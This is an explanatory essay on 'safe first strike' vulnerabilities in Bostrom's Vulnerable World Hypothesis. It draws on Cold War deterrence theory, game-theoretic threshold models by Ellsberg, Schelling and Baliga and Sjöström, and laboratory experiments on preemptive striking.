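# Safe First Strikes and Type-2 Vulnerabilities in Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

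## What a Type-2 vulnerability is

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at policing individuals and settling matters between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and sorted the dangers it covers into four types. Types 2a and 2b arise from incentives and don't require anyone to hate humanity or make a mistake. A technology gives ordinary, self-interested actors a reason to do something enormously destructive, or something slightly destructive that a great many others are also doing.

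### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little care or wisdom in past technology policy. He counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technologies alongside machines, so a black ball could be a new way of organizing people.

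Bostrom's opening example is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb on that principle turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep this secret for long or confiscate all the glass. Sooner or later, people would start destroying cities.

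The VWH starts from a description of the present world, which Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition and which has three features. First, states cannot monitor their populations and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, there is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, especially where states see vital security interests at stake. Third, the world contains many actors with a wide, recognizably human range of motives. Many want money, power, status or comfort, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they had to sacrifice a great deal to do so.

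The word "anarchy" has a narrower meaning in the study of international relations than in Bostrom's paper. Lechner (2017), in *Anarchy in International Relations*, separates three senses: the lack of a common superior, chaos, and a horizontal relation between nominally equal sovereign states. Scholars in the field mostly use the first and third. Bostrom explains in a note that he also means a lack of governance at the bottom. Even well-run states fail to stop every murder, and that failure would matter far more if individuals gained great destructive power. He also treats anarchy as a matter of degree and tries to stay neutral between schools of international relations theory.

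For Type-2a vulnerabilities, though, the older idea explains most of the danger. Even if every government had perfect control of its own population, two of them could still have reason to attack each other. Bostrom suggests that domestic control may even have made this danger worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's capacity to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

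To count as "civilizational devastation" in Bostrom's sense, an event must do at least as much harm as killing 15 per cent of all people, or as cutting world GDP by more than half for over ten years. Fifteen per cent of the people now alive is about 1.2 billion. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by at most about 15 per cent, by the estimate Bostrom gives, and the economy recovered most of the loss a few years later.

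The bar is high but well short of extinction. Bostrom also defines a stricter version, the x-VWH, in which some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe: the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent blighting of its future. He uses the lower bar because he wants to weigh the devastation against his drastic remedies. He thinks that people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably accept a world government if the alternative were a nuclear holocaust, even one with survivors. The choice of bar matters particularly for first strikes because a nuclear war could pass the 15 per cent mark and leave most of humanity alive.

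Bostrom calls the truth of the VWH an open question, and says only that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the hypothesis makes an exception for a world that leaves the semi-anarchic condition. If the world does so in a way that prevents the catastrophe, he describes it as stabilized. Some vulnerabilities also close without any such change, for instance when somebody invents an affordable defence.

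In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the condition "technological development continues" is too ambiguous to support Bostrom's conclusion. He says the urn metaphor makes invention look random, and that all three features of the semi-anarchic condition concern what people do with existing technologies, not how they choose what to invent. He would rather map the space of possible technologies in advance and leave the black balls in the urn. Bostrom had already partly addressed this objection. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, admits that this advice makes no sense if every ball's colour is a complete surprise, and changes the metaphor so that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour.

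The urn metaphor is misleading for Type-2 vulnerabilities because it gives each ball a fixed colour, regardless of who draws it. Bostrom himself remarks that a safe first strike would be a lot less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. Whether such a technology is a black ball therefore depends partly on who holds it and what they think of their neighbours, so knowing more about which technologies are possible would not fix the metaphor.

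### Four types, two kinds of motive

| Type | Example | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets" | Some technology has a hidden risk, and accidental devastation is the default result of discovering it |
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely |
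| Type-2a | "Safe first strike" | At some level of technology, powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic condition, face incentives to use that ability |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | At some level of technology, in the semi-anarchic condition, a great many actors face incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation |

In the Type-0 example, a particle physics experiment produces strangelets, which convert ordinary matter into "strange" matter and destroy the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could be wrong. The glass-and-metal bomb is an example of Type-1. Bostrom's Type-2a example is a Cold War in which, among other changes, submarines were easy to track, so an attacker could hope to escape retaliation. His Type-2b example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one.

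The harder it is to cause destruction with a technology, the greater that destruction must be for the technology to count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. A pathogen that took the same effort to make but killed billions from a single release would count.

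The border between Type-0 and Type-2a is less obvious. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. In Bostrom's altered version, the calculations leave a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and resolving the matter would take another ten years. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would run the same risk first. Bostrom counts this as a Type-2a vulnerability even though nobody in it wants the world to end and the harm is only a probability. He calls such a risk, which one actor's choice imposes on others who did not agree to it, a risk externality.

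Such a case differs from Type-0 in how the same people would have acted if they could have coordinated. If they would still have proceeded because the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks, and the technology then destroyed them, they were unlucky and the case is Type-0. If they would have waited the ten years, they gambled because of the strategic situation, and the case belongs under Type-2a. Type-2a is therefore considerably broader than its nuclear name suggests.

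Type-1 and Type-2 vulnerabilities differ above all in how common the dangerous motive is. Only someone with quite unusual values would blow up a city at great risk to himself. Bostrom observes that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would do so, a handful of actors with that ability would be no great cause for alarm. The situation becomes worrying when normally motivated actors have an incentive to strike, such as the wish to forestall an enemy's attack.

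If *n* actors each have an independent chance *p* of attacking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If *p* is one in a million, the chance that any of them attacks is about one in 111,000. If eight billion people could make such a weapon at home, the same *p* would give an expected 8,000 attackers, which is the Type-1 problem. If a new technology instead gave each of the nine states an even chance of attacking, because each feared that another would strike first, the chance of at least one attack would be 99.8 per cent. The formula is crude because states do not decide independently. One government's preparations make its rival more likely to act.

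Counting the actors is not always simple either. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who claims that for a significant part of the Cold War, people several levels down the chain of command had the authority to launch American weapons. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. Because more than one person in a nuclear state could start a war, some of the danger in a stand-off between states looks more like Type-1.

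Because the motives differ, changing people's minds would reduce the risk from some vulnerabilities much more than from others. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be, so devastation might take one attacker, hundreds, or many thousands, and halving the number of willing attackers would help only in a narrow range of those cases. In a Type-2a case, the relevant actors may be two superpowers or a handful of states, and it could help a great deal if even a few of them became more peaceable.

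Ćirković is more hopeful about the residual. He points out that its membership isn't fixed, and proposes that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalize a significant fraction of its members. If he is right, policy could shrink the residual. But his main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### First strikes, preemption and prevention

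Several terms from Cold War strategy describe situations of this kind. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's forces before the rival can use them. A counterforce attack targets weapons rather than cities. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with devastating force. Crisis stability is higher the less either side in a crisis would gain by striking first. It is high when both sides have a secure second-strike capability, and low when whichever side strikes first can disarm the other.

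Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, complained in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that people confused deterrence with matching the enemy's arsenal. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. A large force does not guarantee that ability, which depends on how much of the force would survive the attack. In his example, a single outdated atomic bomb, carried by an outdated aircraft, could destroy large numbers of the newest jets and missiles.

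Karl Mueller and colleagues, also at RAND, set out the usual distinction between preemptive and preventive first strikes in *Striking First* (2006). A state preempts when it believes that the enemy is about to attack and would rather strike first than be struck first. It attacks preventively when the threat is slower, usually a rival's growing strength, and it prefers fighting now to fighting later on worse terms. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard case of preemption, and its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a classic case of prevention. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence, but usually not preventive ones. Mueller and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, which they call anticipatory attack, because the reasoning behind them is similar.

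According to *Striking First*, that reasoning depends on two quantities: how much better off a state would be after striking first than after being struck, and how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack. To see how they combine, let *P* be the value a government places on continued peace, *F* the value of a war it starts, and *S* the value of a war the enemy starts, with *P* greater than *F* and *F* greater than *S*. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy will attack if left alone. Striking first is then better than waiting only if *q* is greater than (*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *S*). Suppose peace has a value of 0 and being struck has a value of −100. If starting the war has a value of −80, the government should attack only when it is more than 80 per cent sure that the enemy will. If starting the war has a value of −20, it needs to be only just over 20 per cent sure. A "safe" first strike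 is therefore dangerous because a frightened government needs less evidence to justify striking as the strike becomes safer.

The values in that inequality are political as well as military. In October 1973 Israel again considered a preemptive attack on Egypt and saw considerable military advantages in it, but held back because of the political consequences. *Striking First* judges it extremely rare for a first strike to look highly advantageous when the threat also looks nearly certain.

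### Ability, incentive and likelihood

Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability in terms of "some technology", but both kinds of Type-2 in terms of "some level of technology". He does not comment on the difference, but it suits his examples. The glass-and-metal bomb is a single invention, and its discovery could be dated to a particular day. A safe first strike may need several developments together, in sensors, warheads and ways of hiding a launch, and each might look tolerable when it arrives. No single invention would then be the black ball, and banning the last one would leave the others in place.

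A bigger discrepancy concerns likelihood. The VWH and the definition of Type-1 both require devastation to be "extremely likely", whereas the definition of Type-2a requires only that powerful actors have the ability to cause it and face incentives to use that ability. If that definition is taken literally, a world could have a Type-2a vulnerability for centuries and come to no harm, so finding one would not be enough to show that the VWH is true.

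Much then depends on what it takes to "face incentives". On a weak reading, any advantage in going first is enough, so *F* need only be greater than *S*. Many rivalries between nuclear powers probably meet this condition, since an enemy that has lost half its missiles can do less damage than one that has lost none. On a strong reading, the reasons for attacking must outweigh the reasons against it, so *q* must exceed the threshold. Bostrom seems to intend the strong reading, since he writes elsewhere in the paper that the technology "strongly incentivizes" destruction. He also thinks it plausible that states facing a safe first strike would fail to restrain themselves without effective global governance. That further claim about how governments behave does not follow from the definition, because leaders can have a strong reason to attack and still refuse out of scruple, doubt or fear of what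 their own public would do.

By the letter of the definition, the real world of 1960 looks like a Type-2a vulnerability. The Cold War superpowers had the ability to devastate civilization, with arsenals that peaked at some 70,000 warheads in 1986, more than enough to do so. They also had an incentive to strike first, since doing so offered relief from the fear of suffering a first strike. Bostrom notes that before the mid-1960s American war plans leaned much more towards preempting the Soviet arsenal in any crisis. Yet he treats the Cold War as the milder case, adds imaginary technologies to it to get his example, and says that humanity has drawn no black ball so far.

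One way to remove the tension is to read Type-2a as also requiring that devastation be "extremely likely". The Cold War would then qualify only if civilization was very lucky to survive it, and scholars disagree widely about that. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that puts the chance of avoiding a nuclear war between the superpowers below 50 per cent. He also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who hold that the probability of such a war was very low throughout. If the definition instead stands as written, the world has already lived through a Type-2a vulnerability, and the category is more common and less ominous than a black ball.

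The mid-1960s matter on that second reading because nuclear strategists widely believe that the stand-off grew more stable once both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, with missiles on submarines that an attacker could not expect to find. If they are right, the incentive to strike first weakened even though both sides could still devastate each other and the world remained semi-anarchic, with no world authority. We can establish how strong that incentive had been before then, and how close it brought anyone to using the weapons, only by examining the decisions of the people who held them.

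## The nuclear first strike that Bostrom imagined

Bostrom's safe first strike takes place in an altered Cold War. The two superpowers and their rivalry are the same as in history, and only large, technologically advanced states can build nuclear weapons. But Bostrom makes three changes to the technology that let each side retaliate, which together mean that neither side can count on having weapons left to fire back after a first strike.

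### Three supports of deterrence

Strategists put most trust in missile submarines hidden at sea. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes them easy to track, and an attacker who can track them all can hope to sink them all at the start. (He adds in a note that the real ones may at times have been easier to find than people believed.)

A superpower that had lost its submarines would have to rely on land-based missiles, in hardened silos or on trucks. Bostrom therefore imagines that nuclear weapons are more fragile, so that one nuclear explosion destroys other weapons over a substantially larger radius than in reality. Hardening a silo would then protect its missiles much less, and moving a launcher would help less too. If the radius tripled, a single explosion would cover nine times the area, and an attacker would need only a rough idea of where a truck was to destroy it.

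A government with vulnerable missiles can still plan to launch on warning, which means firing them after it detects an attack and before the enemy's warheads land. Bostrom's last change makes launches very hard to detect, so the victim might not learn of the attack until the warheads explode.

Bostrom needs all three changes because any one of these supports could sustain deterrence without the others. If the submarines stayed hidden, fragile silos and invisible launches would matter much less. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains in a later edition of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* that when each side is confident its own forces would survive an attack, neither has much temptation to strike first or much need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. He adds that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving one.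 In Bostrom's world the chance of survival is close to zero, so building more weapons would add much more to a state's power to strike first than to its power to retaliate.

For a time during the Cold War, the United States kept some of its nuclear bombers in the air at all times, and this might still deter a first strike in Bostrom's imagined world. Bostrom mentions that the practice was very expensive and made accidental or unauthorized attacks more likely, but none of his three changes would prevent it. His world would be as unstable as he suggests only if neither side kept enough bombers in the air, or if air defences could stop them.

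On that assumption, whichever side struck first would survive "relatively unscathed", and the other would be utterly destroyed. Bostrom concedes, however, that fallout would reach the attacker's allies and to some degree its own territory, and that the economic shock would bring on a worldwide depression. Nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, could be worse, but war planners at the time largely ignored it. The incentive to attack depends on how much harm leaders expect a strike to do to their own side. A government that wrongly thought a first strike safe could therefore be tempted to launch one, and its error would add to the damage.

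So far the only reason to attack is to avoid being attacked. In a second version, Bostrom supposes that conquest is also profitable. He admits that it is hard to see how anyone could profit from a large-scale nuclear assault, but suggests that automated manufacturing or new energy technology could make physical resources more valuable, or that population growth could make farmland vital again. The attacker might also gain politically, since having shown its willingness to use nuclear weapons, it could coerce third countries more easily. Bostrom cites several scholars who believe that conquest has become much less profitable in post-industrial economies and that this has helped to keep the peace, and one, Liberman, who disagrees. If conquest became profitable again, that would add to the existing causes of war, such as fear, reputation and the influence of belligerent interest groups.

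### The choice between waiting and striking

A government comparing the harm of starting a war with the harm of suffering one must also consider that both sides might strike at once. A simple game that includes this possibility shows how Bostrom's two versions differ. Two states each choose to strike or wait without knowing the other's choice. If both wait, peace continues, and losses are measured from that baseline. A state that strikes while its rival waits suffers a loss *a* from fallout, economic collapse and any retaliation that gets through. If both strike, each loses *m*. A state that waits while its rival strikes loses *d*, the worst outcome.

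| Cost to a state | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | *d* |
| It strikes | *a* | *m* |

Let *q* be the probability the state assigns to its rival striking. The expected loss is *qd* from waiting and (1 − *q*)*a* + *qm* from striking. Striking therefore has the lower expected loss when *q* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *d* − *m*).

Schelling writes the same condition in terms of odds. A state should strike when *q* / (1 − *q*) exceeds *a* / (*d* − *m*). Here *a* is what the state loses by attacking a rival who would have kept the peace, and *d* − *m* is what it loses by failing to attack a rival who strikes.

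Suppose both sides have a secure second-strike capability, so that every kind of nuclear war is about equally ruinous, with *a* at 90, *m* at 95 and *d* at 100. A state should then strike only if it is about 95 per cent sure that its rival will. In Bostrom's world, *a* might be 10, *m* 60 and *d* still 100, and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Trackable submarines and fragile warheads reduce *a* because they weaken the rival's retaliation. Undetectable launches keep *d* well above *m* because a state that has waited cannot launch its own missiles in time.

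Daniel Ellsberg worked out a version of this threshold at RAND and called it the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He assumed that a state that decides to strike always strikes first, so *m* equals *a* and the threshold is *a* / *d*. His main point was that leaders can strongly prefer peace to starting a war and still start one if they are afraid enough. Submarines, hardened silos and mobile missiles all raise the critical risk. If they raise it so far that striking first is no better than suffering a strike, a government would wait even if it were certain that the enemy was going to attack.

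Ellsberg also noticed that the danger depends on how bad peace has become, for example because a government is losing a limited war or facing an uprising at home. Since *a*, *m* and *d* measure how much worse war is than peace, a worse peace lowers all three by the same amount. If it lowers them by 5, the threshold drops from 20 per cent to about 11 in Bostrom's world, but only from 95 to 94 in the world of secure forces. Ordinary political setbacks would therefore be much more dangerous if first strikes were safe.

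Ellsberg applied the idea to a policy of the time, stationing American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, so they would add little to the retaliation the Soviets would face. But they would make an American first strike considerably more damaging to the Soviet Union and more attractive to the United States. Each side's critical risk would fall, and the Soviets would have more reason to expect an attack. Ellsberg concluded that weapons meant to strengthen deterrence could make war more likely.

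Conquest reduces *a*. Suppose an attacker in Bostrom's world loses 10 by striking but seizes resources worth 8. Then *a* is 2, and the threshold is about 5 per cent. If the resources are worth 20, *a* is −10 and the attacker prefers a one-sided war to peace. No threshold remains, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because striking is better for each state whether or not its rival strikes. Both therefore attack, and each loses *m*, which at 60 is much worse than the peace they could have had.

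When *a* is positive, the game is a stag hunt. Each side attacks only if it does not trust the other, so mutual trust is enough to keep the peace. Trust does not prevent war in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that trusts its rival to wait has even more to gain by attacking. A negative *a* for one side alone would be enough for war, because the other side would foresee the attack and do better by striking too.

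### How fear spreads

The threshold does not specify where a state's belief about its rival comes from. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear could create that belief almost by itself. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so. Schelling continues this reasoning until he reaches "so he will; so we must".

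When Schelling tried to model this spiral, it did not appear. He gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, and chose payoffs that made attacking worthwhile once the chance of being attacked passed 50 per cent. If the chance was 20 per cent on each side, neither player chose to attack. If it was 80 per cent for one player and 20 for the other, both attacked. The safer player did so in self-defence, and the other did so because he expected this. The chance of war either stayed where it had started or jumped to certainty, because two calculating players who know these chances have no reason to grow more afraid of each other.

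Schelling did find a spiral when he let the players react by degrees. A nervous man becomes more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened, and his nervousness frightens the burglar. Governments can behave similarly through their warning systems. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but produces more false alarms, so a frightened government that makes its system more sensitive becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Bostrom's undetectable launches would mostly prevent this kind of spiral, since a warning system that detects nothing cannot prompt anyone to act.

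It could start because neither side knows what the other wants. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study the security dilemma, in which weapons that a state acquires for its own defence make its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm as well. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who analysed this dilemma in the 1970s, used the stag hunt to describe it and thought that spirals happened partly because leaders did not understand their situation. Baliga and Sjöström agree that it is unclear why rational leaders would fail to keep the peace if both sides plainly prefer it. But they show that rational leaders can still end up in an arms race if each knows only their own preferences.

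The same argument applies to first strikes. Suppose each government's *a* is equally likely to lie anywhere between −4 and 36, and only that government knows its own *a*. Let *d* − *m* be 40 for both. Each government has a one in ten chance of having a negative *a*, in which case it will strike whatever its rival does. Otherwise, it prefers peace to attacking a rival that was going to wait.

A government facing a 10 per cent chance of attack does better to strike if its *a* is below about 4.4. This brings the share of governments that strike to 21 per cent. But every government can work that out, and at 21 per cent those with an *a* of up to 10.7 should strike too, which brings the share to 37 per cent. The next round of reasoning raises it to 68 per cent, and the one after that to 100. The leaders' reasoning alone drives this increase, since neither side has moved a missile or learned anything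 new about the other.

Making aggressive governments rarer does not necessarily help. If *a* instead lay between −1 and 39, only one government in forty would strike unprovoked, yet the share would still climb to 100 per cent, in nine rounds instead of four. Reducing *d* − *m*, the penalty for having waited, helps more. With the original range of −4 to 36 and a penalty of 10, fear raises the share from 10 to about 14 per cent and then stops, because too few more governments change their minds in each round. For that range, the share reaches 100 per cent only if the penalty is greater than about 19. A state that can still retaliate after suffering a strike loses less by waiting, so secure forces can stop the spiral as well as raise the threshold. Even then, if every government became certain that its rival would strike, they would all strike.

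Baliga and Sjöström's own model concerns buying weapons. Each government that arms bears a private cost, whether or not its rival arms. Every government arms if the costs meet what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. This requires that, for every cost *c*, the share of governments whose cost is no more than *c*, multiplied by the loss from facing an armed rival unarmed, is at least *c*. The condition holds if all costs are equally likely, because the highest cost in the model is less than that loss. It fails if governments with low costs are rare enough, because those with higher costs then have too little to fear.

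*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) uses a similar game to separate greed from fear. Suppose one-sided aggression brings a gain of 5, staying peaceful against an aggressor brings a loss of 50, and each government's private cost of aggression is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. Greed alone would make about 8 per cent of governments aggressive, and fear raises this to a third. Fear doesn't make the rest aggressive because some governments have costs above 50 and would stay peaceful even if they were sure of an attack. If the highest possible cost were 45, there would be no such governments and all would be aggressive. There are also none in the first-strike game, since a state that is certain to be hit always does better by striking.

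Historians have often explained real wars in this way. Jervis argued that in 1914 each continental power thought striking first would bring a major military advantage, so even a country content with the status quo felt great pressure to attack. Baliga and Sjöström warn that such arguments depend on subjective readings of history and inevitably lead to disagreement. When researchers have people play games of this kind in experiments, they can at least fix the payoffs in advance.

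### Why the rivals do not bargain

The political scientist James Fearon asked why the two sides in any war don't reach a settlement, given that fighting destroys things they both value. This question is hard to answer for the first-strike game. When *a* is positive, neither side has to make a concession, because both already prefer peace. When a state would gain from conquest, a settlement would still benefit both sides in principle, because a state that stands to lose 100 could offer its rival more than the 10 the rival hopes to gain from attacking.

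Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can convey information in the arms race game, even though every government wants its rival to hold back, regardless of its own plans, and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Each government calls itself a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to arm. The most aggressive governments and the most peaceable ones both say "dove". Those in between say "hawk", because they most want to know what the other side will do and to match it.

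Two governments that both say "hawk" then refrain from arming, because each has shown that it is not one of the most aggressive. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", peaceful governments refrain and the most aggressive ones arm to take advantage of them. As long as the most aggressive governments are very rare, nearly all talks are between two peaceful ones, and the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

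A few doves are insincere. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who in 1935 accepted a limit on the German fleet of 35 per cent of the British one and did not intend to keep to it. A government that trusted such a dove in Bostrom's world would lose its cities. Baliga and Sjöström also say that their result does not apply to starting wars if the perceived advantage of moving first is large, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Talk might therefore help in Bostrom's first version if hardly any government preferred war to peace, but it would not help once conquest benefited the attacker.

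A formal treaty would be hard to enforce. Schelling points out that breaking an agreement on surprise attack would lead to all-out war, after which neither side could seek compensation. Inspectors also couldn't verify some of the terms in advance. Two governments might agree to make their warning systems less sensitive, but that depends partly on how long each would wait in an emergency before it felt sure it was under attack. This is a form of what Fearon called a commitment problem, in which neither side can bind itself to keep its promise later.

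Schelling would rather change the weapons, since each side can see those. He thinks a state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise the enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can do business only if both have one. In the game, a state that raises its own *a* gives its rival less to fear. By the same logic, Schelling called a weapon that can kill only people, and cannot damage the other side's striking force, "profoundly defensive", because it gives its owner no reason to strike first.

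Most of these remedies require forces that can survive an attack. Such forces might be impossible to build in Bostrom's altered Cold War, which is a large part of why the danger in his example is so hard to escape. If the two sides could hide or protect even one kind of weapon, they could make themselves safer without trusting each other very much.

### Who decides to strike

The game treats a superpower as one person with one set of preferences, who estimates a probability and picks the option with the smaller expected loss. Ellsberg knew this was crude and listed several ways deterrence could fail even when the enemy's calculations seemed to favour waiting. The estimate of those calculations could be wrong, circumstances could change, and the enemy's behaviour could be impulsive, badly coordinated or the unauthorized act of a subordinate.

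Subordinates matter even more if Ellsberg is right about delegated launch authority during the Cold War. Bostrom adds in a note that the number of officers who were physically able to launch, with or without authority, must have been larger still. Suppose that ten officers on one side could each start a war alone, and that each had an independent 10 per cent chance of preferring to do so. The chance that at least one would strike unprovoked is then 65 per cent. If a launch required any two of the ten to agree, the chance would be 26 per cent. Real officers share training and information, so their decisions would not be independent, but a rival estimating its *q* would still need to know who could launch.

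Even at the top, a government may have no settled preference to discover. Schelling doubts that any government has a firm plan for every important contingency, because its decision in a future crisis will depend on which interests prevail and how the collective procedure works that day. He imagines a group that votes on whether to attack. Its members have different thresholds and are sometimes absent. As the danger grows, more members favour striking, so a majority gradually becomes more likely, and the spiral that two calculating individuals avoided can return.

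Departures from calculation can also prevent a war. Schelling mentions that the burglar may have wet ammunition or have forgotten to load his gun, and that if the householder knows this, both are less likely to shoot. A rival would likewise be less afraid of a leader known to have scruples, or of a crew that might refuse an order.

The assumption that there are only two players is also open to question. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, the computer scientist Harvey Dam (2026) studies an agent that has found one rival and cannot be sure who else is nearby. He mainly considers contact between civilizations in space, but the decision has the same structure. He reports that ten of the sixteen treatments he examined assume a known set of players. In one of his examples, the rival is certain to keep attacking. Even then, striking is sure to remain the better choice over two later rounds only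 if the chance that some unobserved party intervenes is no more than about 45 per cent. Over two hundred rounds, the limit is about 4 per cent.

Dam's result applies less strongly to the Cold War, because the superpowers had a fair idea of who else held nuclear weapons. But they could not be sure how those others would behave. Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns with the idea that a mischievous third party might provoke a war between two others through an attack whose source was unclear. Bostrom's undetectable launches would make that easier, since a government that didn't detect a launch might not know who fired the missile.

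## Experiments in which players may strike first

Laboratory games can show whether fear alone makes ordinary people strike, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can remove the other reasons for striking. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, seated two strangers at separate computers and gave each 1,500 yen. For a short period, either could press a button. Pressing it cost 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other player and disabled that player's button. Only the faster press counted if both pressed, and both kept all their money if neither did.

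### A rival who cannot strike back

Nobody in this game gains money by pressing the button, so greed cannot explain a strike. Fear can explain it, and so can spite, because a successful attacker finishes with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500. To tell the two motives apart, Simunovic and colleagues also ran a version in which only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear. One of the 26 players in that position pressed it, compared with half of the players when both could press.

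Twenty-six people are too few to establish how rare spite is. If 15 per cent of people would press out of spite, about one sample of that size in twelve would still include no more than one of them, though even 15 per cent would be far below half.

Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the two-sided game with 176 students at Hokkaido University. Each student started with 1,000 yen and would lose only 500 if attacked, and 19 per cent pressed the button. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who had pressed it said they had worried more that the other player would be faster (5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 3.7 for the rest). The students also rated how satisfied they would be if both players held back, and if they attacked successfully and kept 900 yen. Mutual restraint was preferred by 157 students and the attack by five.

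The researchers conclude that most attackers acted out of fear, but their data on the 34 students who pressed support this less clearly. Seventeen of them preferred mutual restraint, twelve were indifferent, and five preferred a successful attack. Only 11 per cent of all the students who preferred restraint pressed, compared with 17 of the 19 other students.

The threshold model can account for the indifferent players. If they did not mind giving up 100 yen, even slight fear was enough reason to strike. They may also have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just done. Either way, about one student in ten clearly preferred peace but still struck.

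### Strike rates and thresholds

In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play as individuals or in groups of three. Each person started with 500 yen, paid 100 for a successful strike, and lost 400 if the other side struck first. Groups had five minutes to talk in a soundproof room and then made one decision.

The table gives a threshold for each game. If the chance of being attacked is above that threshold, pressing has a lower expected loss than not pressing. The thresholds are based on each side being equally likely to be faster if both press. The strike rates for individuals and groups are calculated from the test statistics that Mifune and colleagues report.

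| Game | Threshold | Players who struck | Rivals who struck | Choice with the lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first experiment | 18% | 50% | 50% | Strike |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second experiment | 18% | 30% | 30% | Strike |
| Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi | 33% | 19% | 19% | Wait |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 40% | 42% | 42% | About equal |
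| Mifune and colleagues, three against three | 40% | 44% | 44% | About equal |
| Mifune and colleagues, three against one | 40% | 72% | 34% | Wait |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against three | 40% | 34% | 72% | Strike |

Holding back maximizes a player's benefit only if the rival is likely to hold back too, although Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, says it clearly does so. In the first experiment, half the rivals pressed, so waiting cost an average of 500 yen and pressing cost 325. Players who feared each other were therefore right to do so, although hardly anyone would have attacked a rival who posed no threat.

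If all the players cared only about money and knew that the others reasoned the same way, the only stable outcomes would be everybody pressing and nobody pressing. In every experiment, some players pressed and others didn't, presumably because people differ in how much they trust a stranger.

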